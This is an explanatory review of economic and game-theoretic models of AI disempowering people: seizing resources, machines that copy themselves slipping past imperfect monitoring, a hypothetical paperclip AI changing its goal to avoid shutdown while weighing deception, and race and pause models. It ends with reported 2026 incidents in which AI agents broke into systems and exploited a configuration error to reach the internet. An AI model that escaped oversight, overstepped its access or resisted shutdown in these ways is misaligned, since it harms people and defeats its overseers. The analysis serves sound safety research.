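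However, the AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person used to make one. If it can take her energy, it gives up a saving of 10 joules and gains 10,000. In Thompson's terms, T is at most 1, because the AI could get at most one video per period by taxing her, while s is 500. The AI would therefore choose to take her energy rather than tax her, however patient it was.

Yudkowsky makes this objection in general terms in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering an argument like Tipler's, that resources are abundant enough for powerful AIs to leave people alone. He points out that the usual calculation of the gains from trade assumes that both sides' workers keep existing whatever happens.

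Yudkowsky applies this to horses, which people stopped feeding when their work was no longer worth the hay, and to Native Americans, of whom he writes: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use all the rest would lose very little by sparing it. An AI that did not care about people would still compare that loss with what people could produce from the light, not with its own total wealth. He thinks it would be odd if people could make more from the light, by the AI's standards, than the AI could.

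A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem of comparative advantage compares trading only with not trading, not with killing the other side and taking its property.

Peaceful trade may not be enough to keep people alive. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, people can always have something to sell and still earn too little to live on. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more optimistic, arguing that people are unlikely to be replaced as horses were because humans and AIs are far from perfect substitutes. It says history supports this view but concedes that nobody can deduce it mathematically.

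In some recent economic models, people also keep working alongside better AIs. In one example from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms gain access to AIs that match the average person. Specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' wages from 2.41 to 1.30, but employment does not fall. Even when AIs are better than specialists at everything, firms may keep hiring people if wages are low enough relative to the cost of computing, but at least as high as what people could get by turning the job down. This supports Thompson's claim that people could remain useful, but the model is of a market in which firms pay for labour and nobody takes the workers' land.

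Thompson's footnote therefore fits an AI that is short of computing power but has plenty of land and energy. That could be true for a while if chips were slow to make. But computers need materials and energy, so an AI could eventually relieve the shortage by taking over the resources that people use. *The benevolence of the butcher* describes a proposal to build AIs that can think but not robots that can do physical work, so that people would still be needed to supply food, minerals and steel. The paper considers it doubtful that people would stop there after failing to stop at AGI.

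*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also predicts that people's advantage will shrink until it lies mainly in work that depends on physical experience or is hard to measure, and it describes even this advantage as precarious. If so, s would rise over time and T would fall. An AI might then tax people for years and take everything later, so a long period of moderate taxation would not show that people were safe.

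### When patience works against people

In Thompson's model, seizing everything gives the AI a large immediate gain and a lower income later, so a more patient AI always has more reason to tax. But the AI may have to build machines to do people's work, which could take a lot of resources.

A moderate cost of replacing people with machines helps people by making seizure less profitable. When S = 100, T = 30 and s = 25, the AI taxes people only if δ is at least 0.93. If it had to spend 60 units on machines to get its 25 units a period, seizure would bring in only 40 at first. The threshold would fall to 0.67, so a much less patient AI would still choose to tax.

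The effect of patience reverses if replacing people takes a large investment that eventually pays off. Suppose that the machines cost 200 units and bring in 35 per period, compared with 30 from taxes. After seizing 100 units, the AI is still 100 units worse off in the first period. It replaces people if

−100 + 35δ/(1 − δ) > 30/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be above about 0.96. Here an impatient AI goes on taxing people, because it does not want to wait for the machines to pay for themselves. A very patient AI makes the investment and takes everything. If Thompson is right that a superintelligence would be patient, that is good news only while people produce more for it than machines could.

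### Restraint among several AIs

Thompson's paper is mainly about when theft reduces an AI's own future income, but an AI might refrain from stealing for other reasons. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi argues, as Salib and Goldstein do, for giving AIs property rights. He expects that AIs would then not steal from people or kill them, because this would undermine a property system they had come to rely on. An AI might also worry that it would be the next victim once a better model overtook it.

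This could protect people even after their work lost its value, which comparative advantage cannot do. But as with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, the AIs could agree to protect only one another's property, and a single dominant AI would face no threat from other AIs.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats the loss of property rights as a real possibility. If people and AIs ran separate economies on one planet, they might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. A sufficiently capable AI might then seize all physical capital and set people's incomes as it liked, perhaps at zero. That would make any policy for sharing the gains from AI irrelevant, so the rest of the paper assumes that people avoid this outcome.

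## When markets select AIs that promote themselves

In most of the models so far, an AI decides whether to take, trade or tax. People could also lose everything to AIs that never make such a decision. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which AIs run production, people own everything, and no machine steals or threatens. Some machines make slightly more copies of themselves than people need. If market prices fail to hold these machines back, they multiply until nothing is left for people to consume. An AI's refusal to build a more powerful successor would not protect people here, because the copies are no more powerful than the original.

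### An economy run by machines

Production in this economy needs hardware and electricity. Each unit of output can become either one unit of new hardware or one unit of goods for people. Hardware wears out after one period, and the supply of electricity is fixed.

For example, suppose there are 100 units of electricity and a machine with e units makes 4e/(1 + e) units of output. The formula is invented, but it behaves like the one in the model.

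| Machines | Electricity per machine | Output per machine | Total output | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Extra machines always raise total output, but each one adds less than the last because they share the same electricity. People do best with 100 machines. With 300, the economy produces 50% more, but all of its output goes into replacing the machines.

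The AI is the software that divides each machine's output between new machines and goods for people. Ely and Szentes describe it by a single number, h. Each machine first makes h new machines, installs its own software on them, and then uses its remaining capacity to make goods for people. People are best off when h = 1, so that each machine makes just one new machine to replace itself. If h = 1.1, ten machines make eleven new ones, and people get fewer goods. Firms still control the electricity and can unplug any machine, which Ely and Szentes regard as a best case for people.

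A competitive equilibrium in this model is a set of prices at which firms maximise profits, nobody can profit by starting another firm, and supply equals demand in every market. In the example, a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of goods each cost 1. A firm pays 2 for a machine and its electricity, then sells one new machine and one unit of goods for a total of 2, so it breaks even.

Ely and Szentes then borrow a test from biology. Suppose a copying error changes h on a few machines, too few to affect prices. The equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if no such group grows faster than the ordinary machines. Altered machines spread only if they leave more than one copy each on average, since each ordinary machine leaves exactly one.

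### When buyers can see the software

If buyers know exactly what software a machine runs, the market can price each kind separately. Suppose a firm owns a machine with h = 1.1. Running it takes 1 unit of electricity and yields 0.9 units of goods and 1.1 new machines. If nobody will pay for the new machines, the firm loses 0.1 by running its machine, so it unplugs the machine and the alteration dies out. A price of zero makes sense to buyers because a machine that loses money is worth nothing.

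However, buyers could also rationally pay a price of 1. A firm that paid 1 for the machine would earn 0.9 + 1.1 − 1 = 1 by running it, and so recover what it paid. Each buyer would pay the full price because it expected the next buyer to do the same, and the altered machines would spread. Ely and Szentes therefore prove only that there is a stable equilibrium that is also best for people, not that every efficient equilibrium is stable. People are safe only if the market marks down machines that over-produce machines, which transparency allows but does not guarantee.

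### When buyers cannot tell machines apart

Now suppose that nobody can see the software. All machines sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity, so the number with h = 1.1 grows by 10 per cent per generation. If they start as one machine in a million, they become as common as ordinary machines after about 145 generations.

The economy has a second equilibrium, shown in the last row of the table. There are 300 machines, and each has just enough electricity to make one copy of itself. This equilibrium is stable because no software can make a machine produce more copies than its electricity allows. People still have property rights to all the electricity, but its price is zero because nobody can use it to make anything to consume.

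*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes this result as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, under which market equilibria are efficient. It cites a 2023 draft of Ely and Szentes's paper, but the latest version appears to be from January 2024.

### Why accurate monitoring does not solve the problem

The main theorem covers the case where buyers monitor the machines imperfectly. They see a reading of how many copies a machine has made, which may be off by up to a in either direction. Ordinary machines make one copy, so their readings lie between 1 − a and 1 + a. Only a reading above 1 + a proves that a machine makes too many copies.

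To be cautious, Ely and Szentes assume that buyers destroy all the copies made by an exposed machine. An altered machine then leaves at least this many surviving copies on average:

h × G(1 + a − h)

Here G(x) is the probability that the error in the reading is no greater than x. Raising h slightly changes this number at the rate

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h),

where g is the probability density of the errors. The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from a higher risk of exposure. As h approaches 1, the first term approaches 1. The second approaches zero, because a slightly altered machine is exposed only if its error is almost the largest possible, and such errors are very rare. A small enough alteration therefore always spreads.

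Suppose that a = 0.1 and that errors become steadily rarer as they get larger, up to that limit.

| Extra copies | Chance of exposure | Surviving copies per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.0050 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.9188 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.5500 |

A machine that makes a tenth as many extra copies has only a hundredth of the chance of exposure. The market can therefore stop large alterations but not small ones. Making the readings ten times as accurate doesn't change this. A machine with 1 per cent extra copies would then have a 50 per cent chance of exposure, but one with 0.01 per cent extra would have only a 0.005 per cent chance and would spread.

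Ely and Szentes conclude that with any opacity at all, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which people consume nothing. They compare equilibria without tracing the path between them, but one is easy to imagine. Once machines that make 1.01 copies have taken over, they are the ordinary ones, so machines that make 1.02 can spread next. If owners could scrap surplus machines for free and kept the best number running, people in the example would lose 1 of their 100 units after the first step. They would have 34 units left when each machine made two copies, and none when each made four.

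### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The theorem allows unlimited time, and the slowest part of the process is the spread of small alterations. In the example with a = 0.1, the fastest-growing machines gain about 0.5 per cent on the rest each generation. At that rate, they would take about 2,800 generations to go from one in a million to as common as the rest. If factories built a new generation of robots every year, people would have about 2,800 years to notice. Software that copied itself every day would take less than eight years. With readings ten times as accurate, the same spread would take about 276,000 generations, or more than 750 years of daily copying. Better monitoring doesn't make the good equilibrium stable, but it could delay the bad one for so long that the instability hardly matters.

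The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with 1 per cent extra copies would have a 5 per cent chance of exposure, and destroying the copies of exposed machines would be enough to stop the extra copying. Ely and Szentes rule this case out by assuming that the probability of an error changes smoothly with its size. That assumption is reasonable for most measurements, but it makes the result less general than "any opacity" suggests.

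A regulator could also make firms scrap machines that are probably sound, which buyers in the model have no reason to do. Suppose it orders firms to scrap the copies of every machine with a reading above 1.09, although ordinary machines can have readings of up to 1.1. Ordinary machines would lose 0.5 per cent of their copies, and altered machines with 1 per cent extra would lose 2 per cent. The altered machines would then leave about 0.990 copies each and the ordinary ones 0.995, so the altered ones would become rarer. In this example the rule works against alterations of every size, and replacing the scrapped copies would take only slightly more copies per machine. Competing firms would not adopt the rule voluntarily. In equilibrium they know that a machine with a reading of 1.095 is sound, and even a firm that bought an altered one would lose nothing as long as its copies sold at the full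 price.

Tiny undetected changes are also harder to explain as copying errors, because a computer can check whether a copied file is identical to the original without anybody understanding what the file does. This check would stop accidental changes in software that people wanted to keep the same. It would not help when developers train a new model for each generation, since the new model is meant to be different and there is no original to compare it with.

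Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests other changes to the model. One is to let costs rise as machines multiply. This would limit their total number, but an altered machine could still spread by replacing ordinary ones. Another is to let people offer the machines better contracts instead of only destroying those they catch. That might work with AIs that had preferences, but the machines in this model have none and follow a fixed rule.

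### Who does the selecting

The assumption that machines copy themselves is far from current practice, in which firms decide which AIs to train, copy and run. The assumption also matters in a wider debate about whether evolution would favour AIs that harm people. Hendrycks (2023) argued informally in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it would. According to *The Selfish Machine*, markets select AIs through intelligent people who can plan ahead and choose docile, obedient ones. Such selection need not produce selfish AIs, even under ruthless competition, but the danger would be grave if AIs reproduced without supervision.

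But planning ahead helps only with traits that people can observe. Firms in Ely and Szentes's economy choose which machines to buy and how much electricity to give them, yet they still spread the altered machines because they can't tell which ones are altered. People may also favour a trait that is bad for them. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) gives the biological example of women who prefer unfaithful men. The women's sons may inherit the trait and spread their mothers' genes, so the preference can survive even though it makes the women worse off. The post asks whether consumers' choices among AI models could work in a similar way.

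In a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios. People control reproduction and decide which AIs are fittest in breeder scenarios, while an open environment determines which are fittest in ecosystem scenarios. Ely and Szentes's economy has features of both, because people control the electricity but machines do the copying.

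According to a statement about that paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that escape the control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This is a problem for the scrapping rule, which works because machines in the model cannot influence their own readings. If an alteration also happened to lower a machine's reading, the rule would remove the machine's competitors and help the alteration spread. The statement adds that breeding made farm animals easier to control, whereas people select AIs for intelligence, which could make them better at deception.

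### Competition that changes what AIs want

Competition could also change the goals of AIs that do make choices. An AI normally has a reason to keep its goal, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI might change its goal to make others treat it better. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, but they argue that a more intelligent AI would see more opportunities to make such a change.

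In their story, a weak paperclip AI expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it was safe from being switched off. It therefore rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. This serves its old goal, because an AI that cares half as much about paperclips still makes more of them than one that has been switched off. The change works only if the AI needs others to treat it well and they can at least partly observe its goal.

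People could benefit from this while the AI still depends on them. In the story, the AI goes on caring about people after it becomes strong enough to ignore them, because its goal really did change. But the original AI would have preferred to fool the programmers, perhaps by hiding a program that would later restore its old goal, so people would need to be good at checking whether the change was real.

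The outcome is worse when many AIs compete. Miller and colleagues call an environment hyper-competitive if AIs compete for resources they need to survive, die if they fall slightly behind, all have the same technology, and do not agree to limit competition. Each AI gives weight p to influencing other agents, for example by being an ally that others can trust, and weight 1 − p to everything else it wants. An AI with a higher p gets more resources.

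Suppose that an AI earns 50 + 50p units a day and needs 70 to survive. It can set p at 0.4 and keep 60 per cent of its weight on paperclips. But if survival takes about as much as its rivals earn, it has to raise p whenever they do, until p is close to 1 for every survivor. Miller and colleagues compare this with firms in a perfectly competitive market, which compete away all their profits. They think the weight on paperclips would probably never reach zero, because each change had to look worthwhile to an AI that wanted paperclips.

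The AIs would all be better off if they agreed on a maximum for p. But each would be tempted to exceed it, perhaps in a way that only one neighbour could see. A few violations could undo the agreement, just as a few AIs building successors could undo the restraint of the rest.

These conditions are much stricter than Ely and Szentes's. Firms often survive for years with lower profits than their rivals, and the first AGIs would probably not all have the same technology. If the conditions did hold, an AI that began with some concern for people could keep that concern only to the extent that people could still help or harm it. Giving an AI a good goal would not be enough if competition later removed that goal.

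### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also argue, without a formal model, that people could lose control even if no AI sets out to take it. They start with why economies serve people. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of income goes to labour.

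AI could break this link if it replaced human labour, even if every firm and customer acted sensibly. A firm that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to one that let faster and cheaper AIs make them. As wages fell, households would have less to spend, and more production would go to whoever still had money, including AI businesses buying from one another.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose mainly because their work is no longer worth paying for. Ely and Szentes's model has no human workers, and people own the firms and the electricity throughout. They lose because machines divert output towards more machines. Owning capital or receiving a basic income could therefore help people in Kulveit and colleagues' account, but in Ely and Szentes's bad equilibrium there would be nothing for them to buy.

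Kulveit and colleagues also try to explain why governments might not step in. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate people and let them vote. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less, just as oil-rich states depend less on their citizens' taxes. It could still pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that gained from AI could also use some of their profits to lobby against restrictions.

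They distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than before but control a shrinking part of the economy. For example, suppose that people's consumption starts at 70 per cent of the economy and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the economy grows by 10 per cent. After 30 years, people would consume about 81 per cent more, but their share of the economy would have fallen to about 7 per cent.

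Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, possibly before the technology has had most of its effects, and he thinks this could slow or reverse the process. The objection applies even more strongly to Ely and Szentes's model, in which consumers only consume. People could not see which machines had altered software, but they would notice the number of machines rising as the shops had less to sell.

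The objection is weaker against relative disempowerment, because people whose consumption is rising have little to protest about until they have lost most of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose watching for it by, for example, measuring AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AIs make. They also suggest taxing AI revenues and restricting what AIs can own. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since limiting AI sacrifices some of its gains, which gives firms a reason to evade the limits. Countries have a similar reason to avoid them, and if only some countries restrict AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

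## How developers and governments divide effort between capability and control

Firms and countries hesitate to limit AI because a rival could overtake them. Developers also face a trade-off between capability and control, because the engineers, computers and money that make an AI more capable could instead help people keep control of it. If developers neglect control, they may switch on an AI that is more powerful than they are and has different goals.

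### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of this trade-off. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds, regardless of the losers' precautions.

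In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is called enmity. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team does not care who wins. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. If µ is large, teams tend to differ a lot in capability, so cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

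Suppose there are two teams and neither knows its own capability or the other's. In equilibrium both choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now higher by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e).

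With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's average payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both took full precautions. But if both were taking full precautions, either team could cut its safety to 0.8 and raise its chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent and its payoff from 0.5 to 0.54. If losing were only half as bad as a disaster (e = 0.5), both teams would take full precautions.

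### More teams, and what they know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. If each of two teams knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. If capabilities are public, the stronger team wins, and its safety depends on its lead, ∆. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team would have to cut its own to s − ∆ to overtake it. This isn't worthwhile if s − ∆ is no more than s(1 − e), the payoff from losing, so the leader can choose s = ∆/e without being overtaken.

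Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1:

| Range of capability (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of five teams expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it bears less of the risk it creates. When capabilities are public, the best two of five teams are likely to be close in capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, because then only weak teams take risks and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

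The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, which is an argument against openness between laboratories. But openness may also build trust and so reduce enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Less enmity always reduces the risk in their model, though sometimes not by much. With two teams that know only their own capabilities and µ = 0.5, the risk falls from 83 per cent to about 67 per cent as enmity (e) falls from 1 towards zero. The stronger team is also the more careful one in this case, so slowing down might only let the less careful team win.

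Nobody has measured µ or e for real laboratories, so these percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot learn from a small accident before a large one.

### How much a society should spend

The race model describes how rivals behave. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead asks how much a society acting as one person should spend on safety. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches, describes this spending as money diverted from the AI race to safety research. In Jones's model, however, the money comes out of consumption, and AI arrives no matter how much people spend on safety.

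People divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. They should spend until the last dollar is worth as much in lives saved as it would be in consumption. If b is the share of income they spend on reducing the risk, this gives

b/(1 − b) = η × δ × L.

Here δ is the risk that remains, and η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. L is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times annual consumption per person, so L is about 180. With δ = 1 per cent and a cautious η of 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 per cent of their income.

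For a more careful estimate, Jones assumes that spending removes risk with diminishing returns and that some risk will remain however much people spend. In his baseline, the risk is 1 per cent without any spending, and at most half of it is removable. Spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

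| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

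People can need to spend less to reduce risk when that spending is more effective. If it is ineffective enough, they should spend nothing. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the baseline saves lives worth about three dollars. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent, that dollar would save lives worth only about 30 cents, and people would do better not to spend it.

Jones bases his claim that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP on reducing AI risk is usually justified on 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best share averages 8.1 per cent. It is at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in a third of them. These figures depend on the ranges Jones chose for his assumptions, and he has no data on how much risk a dollar removes. The case for spending something is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular amount. The case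 for spending something doesn't depend on valuing future generations, because the simulations leave them out.

Even if Jones is right about how much society as a whole should spend on safety, a single country may not want to spend that much. Suppose society consists of five equal countries, and each counts only the benefit to its own people. The first dollar a country spends is then worth about 60 cents to that country, so none of them spends anything. A laboratory that pays for safety research also gets only part of the benefit, and Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund the research.

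### When states would prefer to pause

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two self-interested states would each stop racing towards superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which makes its AI completely safe but delays it. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a disaster, each state loses C.

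Suppose that the states are equally capable, that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and that C = 2. With little uncertainty about the technology, racing against a state that pauses raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. A state's average payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| **State races** | 0.45 | 0.13 |

This is another stag hunt, because each state does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust.

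For other values, let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let s be the safety of a racing state, here 0.85. B measures how much racing speeds a state up. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A state pauses against a rival that pauses if

C ≥ Wq(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) − 1,

and it pauses even against a rival that races if

C ≥ sWq(exp(B) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

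With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the cost of disaster must reach these levels:

| State | To pause if its rival pauses | To pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Its rival | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Equal states both race if C is below 1.6, and both pause without needing any trust if C is above 8.9. When one state leads, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up if C is between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause if C is above 3.6. A lead therefore makes a moratorium harder to start but easier to rely on, because the leader pauses whatever its rival does.

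Reducing the prize for winning to W = 0.7 also helps, lowering the thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a burst of speed then has less effect on who wins.

The race model already allows for disaster to be much worse than losing when e is below 1, although Roussel and colleagues present this possibility as an advance on that model. W and C affect the thresholds only through W/(1 + C), which is the same thing as enmity. The models differ in that Roussel and colleagues' states must choose between two policies, whereas the race model's teams can adjust their safety by any amount.

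The thresholds look low, since few governments would say that extinction is only nine times as bad as losing a race. They would be higher if racing brought the same increase in speed at less risk. If the risk were 1 per cent instead of 15 per cent, the thresholds for equal states would be about 38 and 171. A government might therefore race because it thinks the risk is small, even if it regards extinction as far worse than defeat.

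"Pause" also has an unusual meaning in this model. If both states pause, one of them still wins and gets a safe superintelligence, so the leader keeps its 88 per cent chance of winning. The leader would have less reason to accept a permanent ban on both states, which would remove that chance.

The preprint cites opinion polls, the 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety to show that governments are becoming more worried about losing control. This is weak evidence that states are close to a moratorium, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and a government can become more worried about disaster and about a rival at the same time.

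### What laboratories did in 2026

OpenAI paused some training after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic also paused some training that summer, after its models took unauthorised actions on the internet. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

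In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both organisations it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

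These pauses show that control work can take time away from training, as the race model assumes, but not that a laboratory will choose to fall behind for everyone's benefit. A firm whose agents break into other companies' computers risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it might have stopped for 11 days even if it did not care about preventing a wider disaster.

Anthropic's next decision is closer to the choice in the economic models. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building such a model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from teams that train and run models, and was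 moving more than 100 others.

The leading American firms are often a few months apart, according to Mathur, so a delay of at least six weeks is a sizeable part of a typical lead. This fits the race model with public capabilities, in which the leader uses its lead to take precautions. But Amodei had written in October that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. If its lead was smaller by November, the formula s = ∆/e predicts less caution, unless Anthropic had also grown more worried about a disaster. This case is a poor test of the model because the model fits either way.

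The delay may also have set back development less than it appears to. Smaller research projects continued, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports, and Anthropic released new models on 9 November. Some of the work protects against theft of its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In the race model, every precaution slows a team down, but preventing theft also protects the team's lead over rivals.

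techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Its author still believes that something moved, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). This is better evidence that the trade-off is real than the essay is, since a company about to sell shares has little reason to invent a cost.

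Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's first call for a slowdown, made in September, argues that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the November announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

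All of this is far below the spending in Jones's model. One per cent of American GDP is about $850 per person a year. If the 100 extra staff cost $1 million each, an invented figure, the total would be about 30 cents per American. This comparison leaves out the cost of the delay and what Anthropic and others already spent on safety, but those would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. A firm in the Trust situation would behave this way, because it would accept a long delay only if its rivals had to accept it too. But a firm that expected the law to hurt its rivals more than itself would also behave this way.

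Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that people can build it safely. In the moratorium model, these beliefs correspond to a large winner's advantage and a low risk from racing, both of which raise the cost of disaster at which a state would pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.
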